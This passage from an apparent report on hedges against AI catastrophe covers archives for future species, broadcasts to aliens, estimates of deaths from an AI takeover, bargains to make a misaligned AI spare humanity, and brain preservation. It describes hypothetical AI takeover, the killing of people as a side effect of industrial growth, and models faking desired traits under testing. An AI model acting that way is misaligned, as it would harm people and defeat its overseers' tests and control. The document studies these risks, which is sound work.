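Turchin and Denkenberger also want the new civilisation to recreate humans. A digital human genome takes only about 700 megabytes, and storing many takes little more, because human genomes are 99.9% alike. DNA from hundreds of people would prevent inbreeding. But a genome may not be enough to build a person, since it leaves out much of the machinery of a living cell. So Turchin and Denkenberger would add dried or frozen tissue, and perhaps embryos, though they expect medical ethicists to protest.

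The new humans would also need a culture. Turchin and Denkenberger compare a person raised without one to a feral child, so they would include long recordings of family life and child-rearing. They put the archive's minimum size at 100 gigabytes, enough for a large selection of books and the genetic data.

It is less clear why anyone would revive humans. The message would have to convince its readers that humans were safe to revive, wanted to return and would be useful. It would also appeal to fairness, since we would have given the readers valuable knowledge. But they could keep the knowledge and ignore the request, and we would have no way to respond. Humans are in a similar position with Neanderthals. Scientists have largely recovered their DNA, but the usual view is that reviving them would be unethical.

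Even a successful message might add little value. Turchin and Denkenberger acknowledge that if another civilisation already exists and can settle the galaxy, adding a small human population matters much less than having one civilisation instead of none. A message could add more if it helped its readers survive, and all the value in Christiano's estimate comes from this benefit. The case for a lunar archive therefore depends mainly on its warnings.

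### What people have already sent

The Arch Mission Foundation, a group that wants to place libraries around the solar system, sent a disc of Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels into orbit around the Sun on the first Falcon Heavy rocket in 2018. The group planned to send Wikipedia and digitised DNA next. A later library, etched on thin sheets of nickel, was aboard the Israeli lander Beresheet when it crashed on the Moon in April 2019. Nobody has recovered the library, so its condition is uncertain.

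A library in a wreck on the surface is in the wrong place by Turchin and Denkenberger's standards. An exposed sheet one millimetre thick would wear away in 2.5 to 5 million years, and no beacon marks the library's location. Human descendants who returned to space within a few thousand years might still find it.

Two satellites carry much smaller messages. LAGEOS, launched in 1976 with a plaque by Carl Sagan, should fall to Earth in about 8.4 million years. EchoStar 16 has carried a disc of 100 images since 2012 and will end its working life in a higher orbit, where it could remain for billions of years.

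In an online discussion, somebody asked one of the two people who wrote the lunar archive plan what he thought of the Arch Mission's archive on the Moon. He replied that it wasn't the most cost-effective way to reduce existential risk, but that one could think of it as "plan F", after preventing catastrophes, containing them, keeping society going through them, recovering from collapse, and maintaining a refuge in case everyone else died. The questioner agreed that data on the Moon should be sixth at best.

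### Sending signals before a takeover

None of these archives would be safe from a long-lived AI that searched the solar system. *Plan E for AI Doom*, a forum post in which E stands for extinction, rejects lunar vaults for that reason. It proposes broadcasting a description of humanity into space while people still control the transmitters. An AI that took over later could stop new broadcasts but could not catch the radio waves already sent.

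The signal would say that humans are sentient and want to be reconstructed. It would also set out principles meant to appeal to decent strangers, such as cooperating with peers, refusing blackmail and reducing suffering in any kind of mind, and might include an honest report on how AI alignment failed. A separate part of the plan would distribute leaflets and recordings for people's last days, covering pain relief, psychological first aid and the humane treatment of captive animals. These would be useful in any large disaster, including one that most people survived.

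Commenters mostly criticised the broadcast. One guessed that present technology could reach only a few targets, between 1,000 and a million light-years away, and that nobody would know which stars to choose. Another expected the nearest aliens to be at least 200 million light-years away but was more hopeful, because a friendly civilisation that filled many galaxies could build gigantic receivers to listen for this kind of message. That commenter had asked several AI chatbots how much data a project could send with $10 million and two years. The answers varied widely but were usually around 100 gigabytes, and the commenter asked for someone to check them. Another commenter reported a chatbot's estimate that the plan would need a large share of the world's power.

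A rough calculation suggests that both answers could be right. Suppose a one-megawatt transmitter concentrates its beam ten-million-fold and sends 100 gigabytes over two years. If the only noise were radiation left over from the Big Bang, a perfect receiver 1,000 light-years away would need a dish about 7 kilometres wide. At a billion light-years, the dish would need about 27 times the area of the Sun's disc, which is absurdly large for us but small for a civilisation spanning many galaxies. The electricity would cost about $2 million. However, the beam would cover only a ten-millionth of the sky, and sending an equally strong signal in every direction would take 10 terawatts, roughly half the power humanity uses.

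The more serious problem is that someone has to be in the beam and listening during the right two years. The post's author accepted that signal strength might rule out the idea, and said the main purpose was to get people to think of more things worth doing if extinction seemed certain.

Another objection, from a commenter, was that a superintelligent AI could launch probes at close to the speed of light and so arrive only a few years after the message. That is true for nearby targets. A probe that left two years after the signal and travelled at 99.9% of the speed of light would reach a star 1,000 light-years away about three years after the signal did. If the target were a billion light-years away, the probe would arrive about a million years after the signal.

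Signals from the AI would stay just two years behind at any distance. *Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create* argues that a misaligned AI might spread fastest by transmitting a program that took over whoever received it. It proposes telling any listeners now that later messages from Earth may be dangerous. A one-kilobyte warning is 100 million times shorter than 100 gigabytes, so the same transmitter could repeat it many times. However, the warning conflicts with the plan to send aliens a huge file asking them to build humans, because aliens who took the warning seriously would have good reason to distrust such a file from Earth.

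Some commenters didn't want the plan to succeed. One saw no value in being reconstructed and feared that the AI might capture and torture the new humans. Another thought that truly altruistic aliens would know better ways to create happiness than to revive us. A third doubted that humanity lives by the principles in the message, and someone replied that only the people who sent it would need to.

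### Who would act, and why

| | Christiano's buried message | Lunar archive | Plan E broadcast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to find it | A new species on Earth | A new species on Earth, probably with spacecraft | Aliens in the path of the beam |
| When | After hundreds of millions of years | After about 100 million years | After 1,000 to a billion years or more, depending on distance |
| Why they would act | The advice helps them survive | The same, plus gratitude or fairness if they revive humans | Kindness, or self-defence if the message is a warning |
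| If a lasting AI takes over | It fails | It fails | It could still work |

The buried message requires the least of its readers, who would only have to act in their own interest. Reviving humans would take generosity as well as very advanced biology, so a sender with limited space should put warnings before genomes. The broadcast is the only one of the three that an AI takeover wouldn't defeat, but it needs listeners, and nobody has ever detected any. Discs on landers already going to the Moon cost so little that they may be worth sending even with a very small chance of success. A billion-dollar lander or a ring of nuclear craters would be hard to justify without much better evidence that anyone will come to look.

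## Hedges that depend on the AI sparing people

An AI that has taken over could find the submarines, dig up the vaults and build over the land that a later species would need. People on Earth would then survive only if the AI let them. Several proposals try to make that more likely, based on the idea that the AI would give up almost nothing by leaving people alive.

### What it would cost to spare humanity

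Ryan Greenblatt gives a version of this argument in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025):

1. An AI with all power and no reason to keep people alive would kill them, probably as a side effect of industrial growth. It might, for example, release enough heat to boil the oceans.
2. Keeping people alive would probably delay that growth by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year.
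3. Such a delay would cost the AI well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually control.
4. Even a very slight wish to keep people alive could therefore be enough to save them from this.

The third premise depends on astronomy. The universe is expanding, so every year a few galaxies pass out of reach of any ship that hasn't yet left. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) cites Toby Ord's calculation that a year's delay puts about three galaxies out of reach, or one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe. A month's delay would lose about one part in 60 billion. If alien civilisations are expanding towards us and would claim territory in the meantime, Matolcsi estimates the loss from a year's delay at one part in 100 million at most, which makes the loss from a month about one part in a billion.

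People give up larger shares than that for things they barely care about. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, a post by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Paul Christiano notes that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. A billionth is about $100,000. Most societies would spend far more than $100 a year on helping aliens, or on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

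The ways of keeping people alive that use the fewest resources are unpleasant. The AI could wreck the planet and house the survivors in a shelter, or it could scan people's brains and run them as software (known as uploads). Greenblatt thinks uploading might take only a trillionth of the AI's resources. Preserving the Earth would take more than either option, though he still expects it to take less than a billionth.

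The fourth premise fails for some kinds of AI. If an AI values resources 5% less for each year it has to wait, a month's delay reduces the value of what it wants by about 0.4%, which is about 4 million times a billionth. Greenblatt adds that such an AI would gain less from a slow takeover and be more willing to accept a deal with people. Rival AIs in an industrial race might lose most of their share by falling a few days behind, and Christiano considers this kind of conflict the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. An AI might also never act on a goal as minor as sparing people, just as people and organisations often neglect their minor goals.

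### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would kill about half of all living people on average, with a 25% chance of human extinction. He defines extinction as every human dying within 300 years because of the takeover. He counts it as death if people's brains are rewired so that they become someone else. He also counts forced uploading if the person would object to it on reflection, but not uploading with consent.

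He starts with industrial growth. He puts the chance that the AI has at least a slight motive to keep people alive at 85%, and the chance that a slight motive isn't enough at 20%. This gives about a 70% chance that the AI has a motive and that it is sufficient. After adjusting for a 30% chance that the AI cares much more strongly, and for the possibility that it doesn't want rapid growth, he arrives at a 25% chance that industrial growth kills a large share of humanity. The table adds his other two causes of death.

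| Cause of death | Deaths, including extinction | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 25% chance that a large share of people die | 15% |
| An AI that wants people dead or drastically altered | 8% chance that many people die | 4% |
| The takeover itself, if industrial growth doesn't kill everyone | 25% of people die on average | 5% |

The chances of extinction add up to roughly 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die. That adds 26 percentage points, bringing the expected share of people who die to about 50%.

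Greenblatt describes the notes as "pretty low-effort", and every input is a guess. The argument about cost depends most on the 85% figure. A commenter who found his reasoning sensible put the chance that an AI would care even slightly at no more than 10–15%. At 15%, there would be only a 12% chance that the motive was both present and sufficient.

A tiny preference for human survival wouldn't stop an AI from killing millions during the takeover itself if that made victory more certain. Greenblatt expects weaker AIs to kill more people, since they would have more trouble winning otherwise. Failed takeover attempts by other AIs could also kill many people.

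He doesn't think his estimates should change many decisions. Someone who came to believe a takeover would kill 25% of people rather than 90% should still try hard to prevent one. Even a takeover that killed nobody would be a total loss, because people would lose control of nearly everything and the future would probably be much worse.

The estimates matter more for hedges that act on the AI's motives, because these save lives only if the AI would otherwise have killed people. If an AI already has a 70% chance of sparing people from its industry, such hedges can raise that chance by at most 30 percentage points. If the chance is 12%, they could raise it by up to 88 points, but an AI that unlikely to care about people is probably also much harder to influence.

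### Soares's opposing case

Soares argues that an AI with no interest in people would have several reasons to kill them. It could burn living things for energy, or capture the Sun's light and leave the Earth to freeze. People who had built one superintelligent AI might build a rival to it, and killing them would be easier than watching them forever. A commenter replied to the last point that even several AI guards per person would use little energy compared with people's bodies.

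Greenblatt and Soares agree that a completely indifferent AI would kill everyone, but they disagree about how likely complete indifference is. Soares thinks that making an AI care even slightly about people, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as aligning it completely. In *Niceness is unnatural*, he argues that human kindness depends on many details of how human minds work. Those details would differ in a very different mind, and people might not recognise the result as kindness.

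A slight concern for people might also not be enough to get them any resources. Suppose an AI sets aside a billionth of what it has for "beings like humans". It could keep 8 billion existing people alive, or build trillions of simple programs that resemble cheerful people and never cause trouble. If it prefers the programs, the existing people get nothing, however few resources they would have needed. The argument that an AI would spare people because they need only a tiny share of its wealth is therefore incomplete, since the AI would also compare sparing them with other uses of the same resources.

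Soares considers it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something like humans, but he doesn't count a world of improved copies of humans as survival. He compares such an AI to people who set out to preserve nature but also change it, for instance to end the suffering of wild animals.

Christiano replies that preferences form in messy ways, and that there are many ways an AI could care a little about the civilisation that created it. He can see an argument for putting the chance of slight concern at 50%, but not at 10%. Today's AI systems also learn from a vast amount of human writing and are rewarded in training for considerate answers, which makes some concern for people more likely than in a mind with no human influence. This training is much weaker evidence about whether that concern would survive a large increase in the system's abilities, or apply to actual people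 rather than to copies that the AI preferred.

Soares doesn't claim to be sure that everyone would die. He allows that humanity might get a small future inside a computer or in a zoo run by aliens. He says he hasn't thought much about those possibilities because he cares more about the loss of the rest of the universe.

### Influencing which misaligned AI takes over

Developers who can't make an AI system safe may still be able to influence what kind of misaligned system they get. Lukas Finnveden calls such efforts backup plans in Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024) and stresses that they would be much worse than building an aligned AI.

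Among other things, he would like such a system to lack spite, meaning that it doesn't value frustrating what others want. Human sadism shows that spite can arise without anyone intending it.

Another is diminishing returns, where each extra unit of resources is worth less to the AI than the last. Suppose an AI has a 70% chance of seizing everything by force and gets nothing if it fails. If it values every unit equally, it will refuse any settlement that gives it less than 70% of the resources. If their value grows only with the square root of the amount, it will settle for 49%. If their value grows with the tenth root, it will settle for less than 3%. Such an AI might make a deal while people still had some power to resist, which could also prevent many of the deaths that Greenblatt expects from the takeover itself.

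The AI's decision theory may also matter. An agent that follows causal decision theory considers only what its choice will cause. One that follows evidential decision theory also treats its choice as evidence of what similar agents will do. An AI that reasons this way might cooperate with distant civilisations it can never meet, and some of those might want it to treat humans well.

Finally, Finnveden would like the AI to care somewhat about people getting what they themselves want. Developers could try to train this directly. They could also treat AI systems decently, so that a system that had learned a sense of justice would have a reason to treat people well in return.

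These traits may be easier to produce than alignment. Human values are complicated, and a willingness to accept correction may be unnatural in a very capable system. A lack of spite is simpler, so a training method could produce it even if it failed to produce the other two.

Finnveden proposes studying how training shapes the "personalities" of language models. He suggests, for instance, comparing models trained only on zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, with models that also play cooperative games. Researchers could then let each model choose either 10 points for each player or 9 for itself and none for the other. A model that keeps choosing the second option is giving up a point to hurt the other player, unless it has mistaken the game for a contest.

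The researchers would repeat the test in unfamiliar settings, such as dividing water between two towns. They would also vary the model's role, asking it to judge what is right, advise someone or act for itself. If the models still differed, the games had probably changed more than a narrow habit.

Fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) may produce only a shallow change that disappears in new situations. Finnveden therefore has somewhat more confidence in traits that result from large differences in how developers build and train a model. As a last resort, developers could train several models under different conditions and deploy the one that performs best in tests. He calls this a "hail-mary effort" because the models might realise what the testers want and fake it. Experiments also cannot give an AI real power over everyone to see what it does.

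### Appeals to the AI and data for restoring people

Some people have written open letters asking a future superintelligence to spare humanity. They argue that humans may turn out to be useful, that keeping humans alive could take fewer resources than recreating them later, and that other AIs or aliens might distrust a system that had killed its makers. Some also warn that the AI might be in a simulation that tests its behaviour, or that its creators might have hidden a trap in its code.

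The letters are unlikely to persuade a superintelligence, because it would already know these arguments. They might have more influence earlier, as training text for AI systems, but a 5,000-word letter would make up only one part in 2 billion of a 10-trillion-word training set. Finnveden's experiments would be a better way to learn whether such text changes a model's behaviour. Letters that contain threats could do harm by presenting people as enemies.

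A letter can also be evidence of what people would do for an AI that spared them. Matolcsi says he published his proposal mainly to provide such evidence. The proposal promises the AI payment and doesn't depend on it feeling sympathy.

People could also store data that would let an AI bring humans back if it killed them and later had a reason to. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would save people's brain-states and sell them to aliens. Human genomes are nearly identical, so the differences among 8 billion of them might fit into about 5,600 terabytes. The hard disks would cost about $84,000, though sequencing everyone would cost far more.

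A genome would produce a new person, much like an identical twin of the one who died. Restoring the same person would require a record of the brain, which brain preservation aims, in part, to provide. In either case, the data would have to survive the takeover, and whoever held it would decide what kind of life the restored people had.

### Insurance between possible worlds

In Matolcsi's proposal, people in worlds where alignment succeeds use some of their resources to save people in worlds where it fails. After settling a large part of the universe, a successful humanity would run many simulations of civilisations about to build advanced AI. The simulations would be good enough to fool an AI that was barely able to take over a planet.

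If a misaligned AI took over inside a simulation, the simulators would watch what it did. They would give it 10 planets in the real universe if it stopped other dangerous AIs, left people free, and altered itself so that it would not harm people for at least a billion years. It would have to make this change before it became clever enough to check whether its world was real. An AI that harmed people would get at most a computer to run on.

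An AI that takes over the real Earth faces the same choice, because it can't tell that its world is real. Let s be the probability it gives to being in such a simulation. If it spares people, it gains 10 planets with probability s and loses one with probability 1 − s. It should spare them if

10 × s > 1 − s

which is true if s is above 1/11, or about 9%.

For people who don't yet know whether alignment will succeed, this works like insurance. If success has a 50% chance and a successful humanity runs one simulation, humanity gives up 5 planets on average and gets half a planet on average. Matolcsi accepts that this is a bad deal for anyone who values all planets equally. He would take it because he doesn't want his friends and their children to die, and he cares much less about having a few more planets in a future that already has a vast number.

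The lowest possible premium depends on how often humanity succeeds. Let w be the share of worlds like ours in which it does, and c the share of its resources that an AI gives up by sparing people. A successful humanity then has to pay at least this share of its own resources:

premium = c × (1 − w) ÷ w

The table sets c to Matolcsi's upper estimate, one part in 100 million. It assumes that the AI values all resources equally and controls as much in failed worlds as humanity does in successful ones.

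| Share of worlds in which humanity succeeds | Minimum premium as a share of its resources |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 100 million |
| 10% | 9 in 100 million |
| 1% | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | About 1% |
| 1 in 100 million | Nearly everything |

Matolcsi thinks enough people care about this to contribute one part in 10 million, which would cover the premium if w is at least 9%. The premium rises with the danger, because there are more failed worlds to save and fewer successful ones in which people can contribute. The cost of a printed archive does not depend on the risk.

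Nothing obliges a successful humanity to keep its promise. Commenters compared the promise to a child's vow to spend any future fortune on comic books. Matolcsi replied that an adult might well keep a promise to spend one part in 100 million of a fortune on comic books. Another commenter advised promising only to think the matter over carefully, since trading with unseen civilisations could expose people to blackmail.

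Matolcsi also lists cases in which the offer would fail. An AI might dismiss simulations as fantasy, or want something so cruel that no decent person would give it planets. It might also use weapons of mass destruction to win quickly, because taking power before its rivals would be worth far more to it than 10 planets. He would reduce the number of planets in proportion to the number of people it killed, but he doubts this would deter it.

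### Soares's objections to the trade

Soares had criticised weaker versions of the idea in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*. In one version, people ask an AI for part of the universe and promise to pay for it out of that same part, which can't leave the AI better off. Matolcsi's proposal avoids this problem because the payment comes from worlds where people won without the AI's help.

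In the comments on Matolcsi's post, Soares objects that there may be very few worlds where alignment succeeds. Both men are mostly thinking of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which history keeps splitting into branches. An engineer may give a bridge a 50% chance of holding, but if its steel is too weak, it will fall in nearly every branch. Similarly, people could give alignment a 20% chance even if it fails in nearly every branch from here. If success would take 75 lucky coin flips, only about one branch in 38 sextillion survives. On Soares's rough calculation, the survivors then couldn't buy the other branches a single star, even with everything they had.

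Matolcsi answers that the relevant worlds needn't have split from ours recently. Over 50 years, small chance events would lead to different people being born, and Soares agrees that this could greatly improve the odds in some branches. But he points out that those survivors would be less like us and would have many more failed populations to save. Matolcsi replies that there would be many more successful branches too, and that only the ratio matters. The formula supports this, because the premium depends only on w and c. But the formula doesn't determine w, and nearly every civilisation that faced the hardest version of the alignment problem could fail to solve it.

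Soares also argues that the number of simulations is irrelevant to an AI that cares about the world outside them, because a million simulations that offer 10 planets each are worth the same to it as a single deal for 10 million planets. Matolcsi agrees that this holds for an ideally rational AI, but he thinks the first AI to take over might reason less perfectly and take the number into account.

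Other bidders could offer the AI more than humanity could. A commenter suggested that a victorious AI could run its own simulations that reward young AIs for ignoring human offers. Matolcsi thinks humanity would usually outbid such an AI, because an AI that values all planets equally wouldn't give up more than one planet to gain one, while some people would give up many to save the Earth.

Soares withdrew one objection, that survivors could never work out which civilisations had really failed or what their AIs wanted. Matolcsi proposed a bet on the question and, while they were negotiating its terms, persuaded him that this difficulty needn't prevent the trade. Survivors could, for instance, wait until a real species in their territory was about to release a misaligned AI, and make the offer to that AI.

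Soares still thinks this reduces the plan to the possibility that aliens buy humanity from the AI. They wouldn't need a simulation, since they could openly offer the AI a price. Some might make that offer as part of a mutual bargain, and he concedes that their share isn't vanishingly small. Others would have their own purposes, so he expects any resulting future for people to be strange rather than pleasant.

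If he is right, people can do little about it now. Aliens would decide for their own reasons whether to reward the AI, and a successful humanity could run the simulations without having promised anything. Publishing the offer takes almost no effort, but it probably changes very little.

### Survival that is worse than extinction

An AI that kept people alive might also keep them in misery. A hedge that makes survival more likely could then do harm, depending on how much of the survival it adds is miserable. Give extinction a value of 0, a decent life under the AI a value of 1, and a tormented life a value of −k. If a share b of the added survival is torment, the hedge does more good than harm when

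b < 1 ÷ (1 + k)

b has to be below about 9% if torment is 10 times as bad as a decent life is good, and below about 1% if it is 100 times as bad.

An AI that is merely indifferent to people gains nothing by tormenting them. If it keeps people in a shelter with as few resources as possible, their lives might be poor, but many would still prefer that to death. When people make appeals or offers to the AI, they could ask it to let anyone refuse uploading or end their own life, so that fewer people would be trapped in an existence they didn't want.

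Torment is more likely if the AI has strong preferences about people in particular, perhaps because humans featured so heavily in its training. Greenblatt thinks an AI is unlikely to actively want to harm people. Even if an AI had such preferences, he expects the results to be much less bad than deliberately maximised suffering. He is more worried about threats, in which one AI harms people to pressure another party that cares about them. Such threats would probably lead to outcomes worse than death.

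The risk differs between hedges. Training an AI to be less spiteful makes both killing and cruelty less likely. Training it to care about people may save them, but a distorted form of concern could lead it to control or remake them, and its enemies could threaten people to gain leverage over it. Under Matolcsi's offer, the AI would mainly need to leave people alone, so it would have less reason to interfere with their lives.

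Finnveden suggests research on surrogate goals, a defence against threats. An AI that cared about people would also come to care about something harmless, such as a pile of worthless tokens, and would concede as much to protect the tokens as to protect the people. A rival could then threaten the tokens instead and have the same bargaining power. If negotiations failed, the rival would destroy the tokens and leave the people unharmed. Finnveden proposes testing whether current language models can adopt such goals and would keep them when modifying themselves or designing their successors.

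## Preserving brains to lower the cost of waiting

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, most of them from illness and old age. If advanced AI could cure most of what kills them, each year of delay to make it safer would deprive tens of millions of people of a longer life. The investor Marc Andreessen has called deaths that AI could have prevented a form of murder.

Brain preservation, also known as cryonics or biostasis, is one possible answer, because it would give people who die during the delay some chance of revival. If that made people more willing to wait, it would help prevent a catastrophe as well as hedge against one.

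### The case for haste

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares launching a superintelligent AI to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. In his simplest model, humanity either launches the AI now or never does. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly world life expectancy (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). With it, he supposes, new medicine would hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live about 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching gives people a longer life expectancy when

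(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

x < 1 − 40 ÷ 1,400 ≈ 97%

The break-even risk depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If the new medicine added only 20 years to the average life, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40 ÷ 60, or 33%.

The model also leaves a lot out. It counts only people who are alive now, so extinction is no worse than 8 billion separate deaths. The thousandth year of life is worth as much as the next one, though Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them. And the model excludes the option of launching later, when AI might be safer.

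His later models allow for delay, impatience and extra years being worth less in a long life. In most of them, the best delay is between a few months and several years, and longer if the initial risk is very high. He thinks a pause would do the most good once developers have a system they could deploy, because they could then test that system. He leaves future generations for another paper and says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

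Commenters on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected to its focus on people now alive. One argued that earlier generations, reasoning the same way, would have risked everything for a very slim chance of immortality. The reply was that the paper only works out what follows from one moral view, which might be part of a more plausible one. In *full speed ahead*, Haggstrom, who at 58 has a personal stake in both ageing and AI, calls speeding up AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

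### What a chance of revival would change

In August 2026 the neuroscientist Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston proposed brain preservation as a response to this case for haste. According to the Cryonics Society's summary of his essay, people would feel less pressure to rush AI if the dying had a plausible way to reach future medicine. He adds that anyone who expects AI to reverse ageing should hesitate to call a well-preserved brain beyond saving.

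Bostrom doesn't discuss preservation in the main text, but he accepts the principle behind the argument. He writes that if people knew age-related decline was about to slow by 90%, it might make sense to wait 50 years for safer AI, because they would be less likely to die in that time than they now are in ten years.

Neither of them calculates what preservation would do to the 97% figure, but a rough calculation is easy. Suppose that everyone who dies without the AI has a 25% chance of revival into a 1,400-year life. Waiting is then worth 40 + 0.25 × 1,400, or 390 years, and the condition for launching becomes

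x < 1 − 390 ÷ 1,400 ≈ 72%

Each additional percentage point in the chance of revival lowers the break-even risk by one point. The calculation assumes that everyone gets preserved, that 25% is the chance of actually being revived, and that revived people live as long as anyone else. It also assumes that years in the distant future count as much as years now, and that somebody can revive the dead without first taking the same risk with AI.

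Lowering the threshold from 97% to 72% would change few people's minds. Someone who puts the risk at 10% should launch under either threshold, and only someone who puts it between 72% and 97% would switch from launching to waiting.

Preservation matters more to the question of when to launch. In Bostrom's second model, each person has a 2.5% chance of dying in each year of waiting, while safety research steadily lowers the risk from AI. The table starts with a 50% risk that falls by a tenth each year, and adds to his model a chance that people who die during the wait are revived if the launch succeeds. If the launch fails, preserved people are lost along with everyone else.

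| Chance of revival after a successful launch | Best time to wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 5% | 9.9 years | 18% |
| 25% | 12.4 years | 13% |
| 50% | 17.3 years | 8% |

A 25% chance of revival justifies three more years of safety work, and a 5% chance justifies about six more months. The assumed death rate affects the best wait more than either of these chances does. A constant rate of 2.5% a year gives the right average lifespan, but it is about three times the share of people who die each year, because most deaths come late in life. At the actual rate of about 0.8%, the best wait would be around 20 years even without preservation, though somewhat less after accounting for the ageing of today's population.

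### Fixing and cooling a brain

Preservation assumes that long-term memory and personality depend on the brain's physical structure, especially the connections between its cells, and not on its moment-to-moment electrical activity. The two main methods are cryopreservation and fixation. In cryopreservation, technicians replace much of the water in the tissue with chemicals that limit ice crystals, and cool the tissue to a very low temperature. Fixation uses aldehydes, which link proteins together and stop them from decaying. Aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation combines the two, with fixation first and cold storage afterwards.

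Both methods usually involve pumping chemicals through the blood vessels, so timing is crucial. Once the heart stops, clots form and cells begin to break down. Researchers can start on an animal while it is deeply anaesthetised and its heart is still beating. In *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2026) write that they know of no country that allows this for people, even for a patient who has chosen an assisted death. Preserved human brains are therefore likely to be in worse condition than the best-preserved animal brains.

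There is good evidence that memories can survive a pause in brain activity. McKenzie, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Sparks and colleagues (2024), in *Structural brain preservation*, point to operations in which surgeons cool a patient until the brain's electrical activity stops, with little effect on long-term memory or personality. Some avalanche survivors have also recovered after long periods without blood flow to the brain. But these brains were still alive, were cold for a fairly short time, and had not been chemically fixed.

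The most direct evidence from frozen animals comes from a worm with about 300 neurons, compared with 86 billion in a person. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* (2026) describes an experiment in which worms that had learned a behaviour still showed it after cryopreservation and revival. One of the paper's authors ran the experiment, and no independent group has repeated it.

No one has revived a preserved person. A fixed brain can't be warmed up and restarted, because its proteins are locked together. Revival would require either repairing the brain molecule by molecule or uploading it, which means creating a whole brain emulation. People disagree about whether the emulation would be the same person.

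### What neuroscientists and physicians think

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie surveyed both groups. *What are memories made of?* (2025) reports the first survey, and the physician study above is the second.

| | Neuroscientists | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Date | August to October 2024 | October 2025 |
| Respondents | 312: 33 experts on the physical basis of memory and 279 people from a computational neuroscience conference | 334 in the United States: 150 in primary care and 184 other specialists |
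| Scenario | A brain successfully preserved with the combined method | A patient preserved within minutes of cardiac arrest, with scans and biopsies showing intact structure |
| Question | Does it hold enough information to decode at least some long-term memories, in theory? | Does it still hold much of the information behind memory and personality, so that revival may be possible one day? |
| Median answer | 41% | 25.5% |

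The neuroscientists' answers clustered around 10% and 75%, so relatively few of them gave answers near the overall median. The memory experts gave a median of 30% and the conference group 50%, although with so few experts the difference could be due to chance. When the researchers asked whether someone could in theory build an emulation that reproduced the original brain's long-term memories, the median was 40%, or 62% if scientists had also recorded the brain's activity during life.

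Only 12% of the experts and 7% of the conference group responded. The invitation email didn't mention preservation, which makes it less likely that enthusiasts chose to take part. One of the three researchers works for the European Biostasis Foundation and another is Zeleznikow-Johnston himself, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

The physicians' 25% figure is for the chance that the information survives under ideal conditions, though the Cryonics Society describes it as the chance of eventual revival. When Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked the physicians how plausible it was that preservation could allow some form of revival, 28% called it plausible and 47% implausible.

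Actual revival requires several more things to go right. The median neuroscientist gave a 50% chance of a human brain emulation by about 2125, so a brain stored today might have to wait a century. If a storage provider has a 1% chance of failing each year, it has a 37% chance of lasting that long. Suppose there is also a 50% chance that the real procedure matches the ideal one, and a 50% chance that somebody then develops a way to revive the person and uses it. Multiplying these guesses by the physicians' 25% gives a revival chance of about 2.3%. The break-even risk in the simple model would then be about 95%, and the best wait in the timing model would increase by about three months.

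Superintelligent AI might shorten the century of storage and make revival far more likely, as Zeleznikow-Johnston hopes, but it couldn't recover information that decayed before the preservative chemicals reached the brain.

### Price and demand

Preservation organisations report that they have preserved several hundred people worldwide and that thousands more have signed up, according to Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues. In the early 2020s the Cryonics Institute in Michigan charged about $28,000, while Alcor in Arizona charged $200,000 or more to preserve a whole body.

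For an individual, that could be a reasonable gamble. If a revived life is worth $11.8 million, the value US agencies have used for an ordinary life, preservation would break even with a revival chance of about 0.24% at the lower price and 1.7% at the higher. Preserving all 62 million people who die each year would cost society about $1.7 trillion at the lower price, or roughly 1.5% of world output, though the price would probably fall at that scale.

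Demand may be a bigger obstacle than cost. In *Swiss public attitudes to human cryopreservation* (2026), 87% of 249 respondents said that preservation should be a matter of personal choice if it met high medical standards. But people can support that choice without wanting to be preserved themselves, so the several hundred people preserved so far are a better guide to demand. If 1% of dying people chose preservation and each had a 25% chance of revival, the best wait for the whole population would grow by little more than a week.

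### Would anyone slow down?

People who had arranged preservation might still want AI launched soon. A patient with a month to live might think that launching now carries a 20% risk of killing everyone, so an immediate launch would give her an 80% chance of a long life. Waiting might cut the risk to 5%, but if she had only a 25% chance of being revived after a safe launch, her overall chance would be about 24%. She would prefer to wait only if her chance of revival were above 84%. Younger people have less reason to hurry, since most would live through a ten-year delay.

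Zeleznikow-Johnston also doubts that fear of death is AI companies' main motive. Their leaders are mostly middle-aged, with decades of ordinary life ahead, and he thinks money and power are likelier motives. But a company that wants to move fast for those reasons can still defend its speed by saying that people are dying, and that defence would be somewhat weaker if dying people had another option.

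People do use the medical argument in this simplified way. *Import AI 445* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, introduced Bostrom's paper with the line "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it", though it added that a pause near the end might make sense. A credible preservation service would give critics a better reply to that line. It would not reduce competition between companies or countries, which would push developers to hurry even if nobody were dying.

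## What AI developers have been asked to preserve and what they have done

The leading AI companies hold much of what an archive would need. They have collected huge amounts of text to train their models, and they have the storage to keep it and the money for projects that volunteers can't afford. Their researchers also know things about controlling AI systems that nobody has published, either because the details are commercially valuable or because no one has had time to write them up. Outsiders can print the published papers but would need the companies to preserve this unpublished knowledge.

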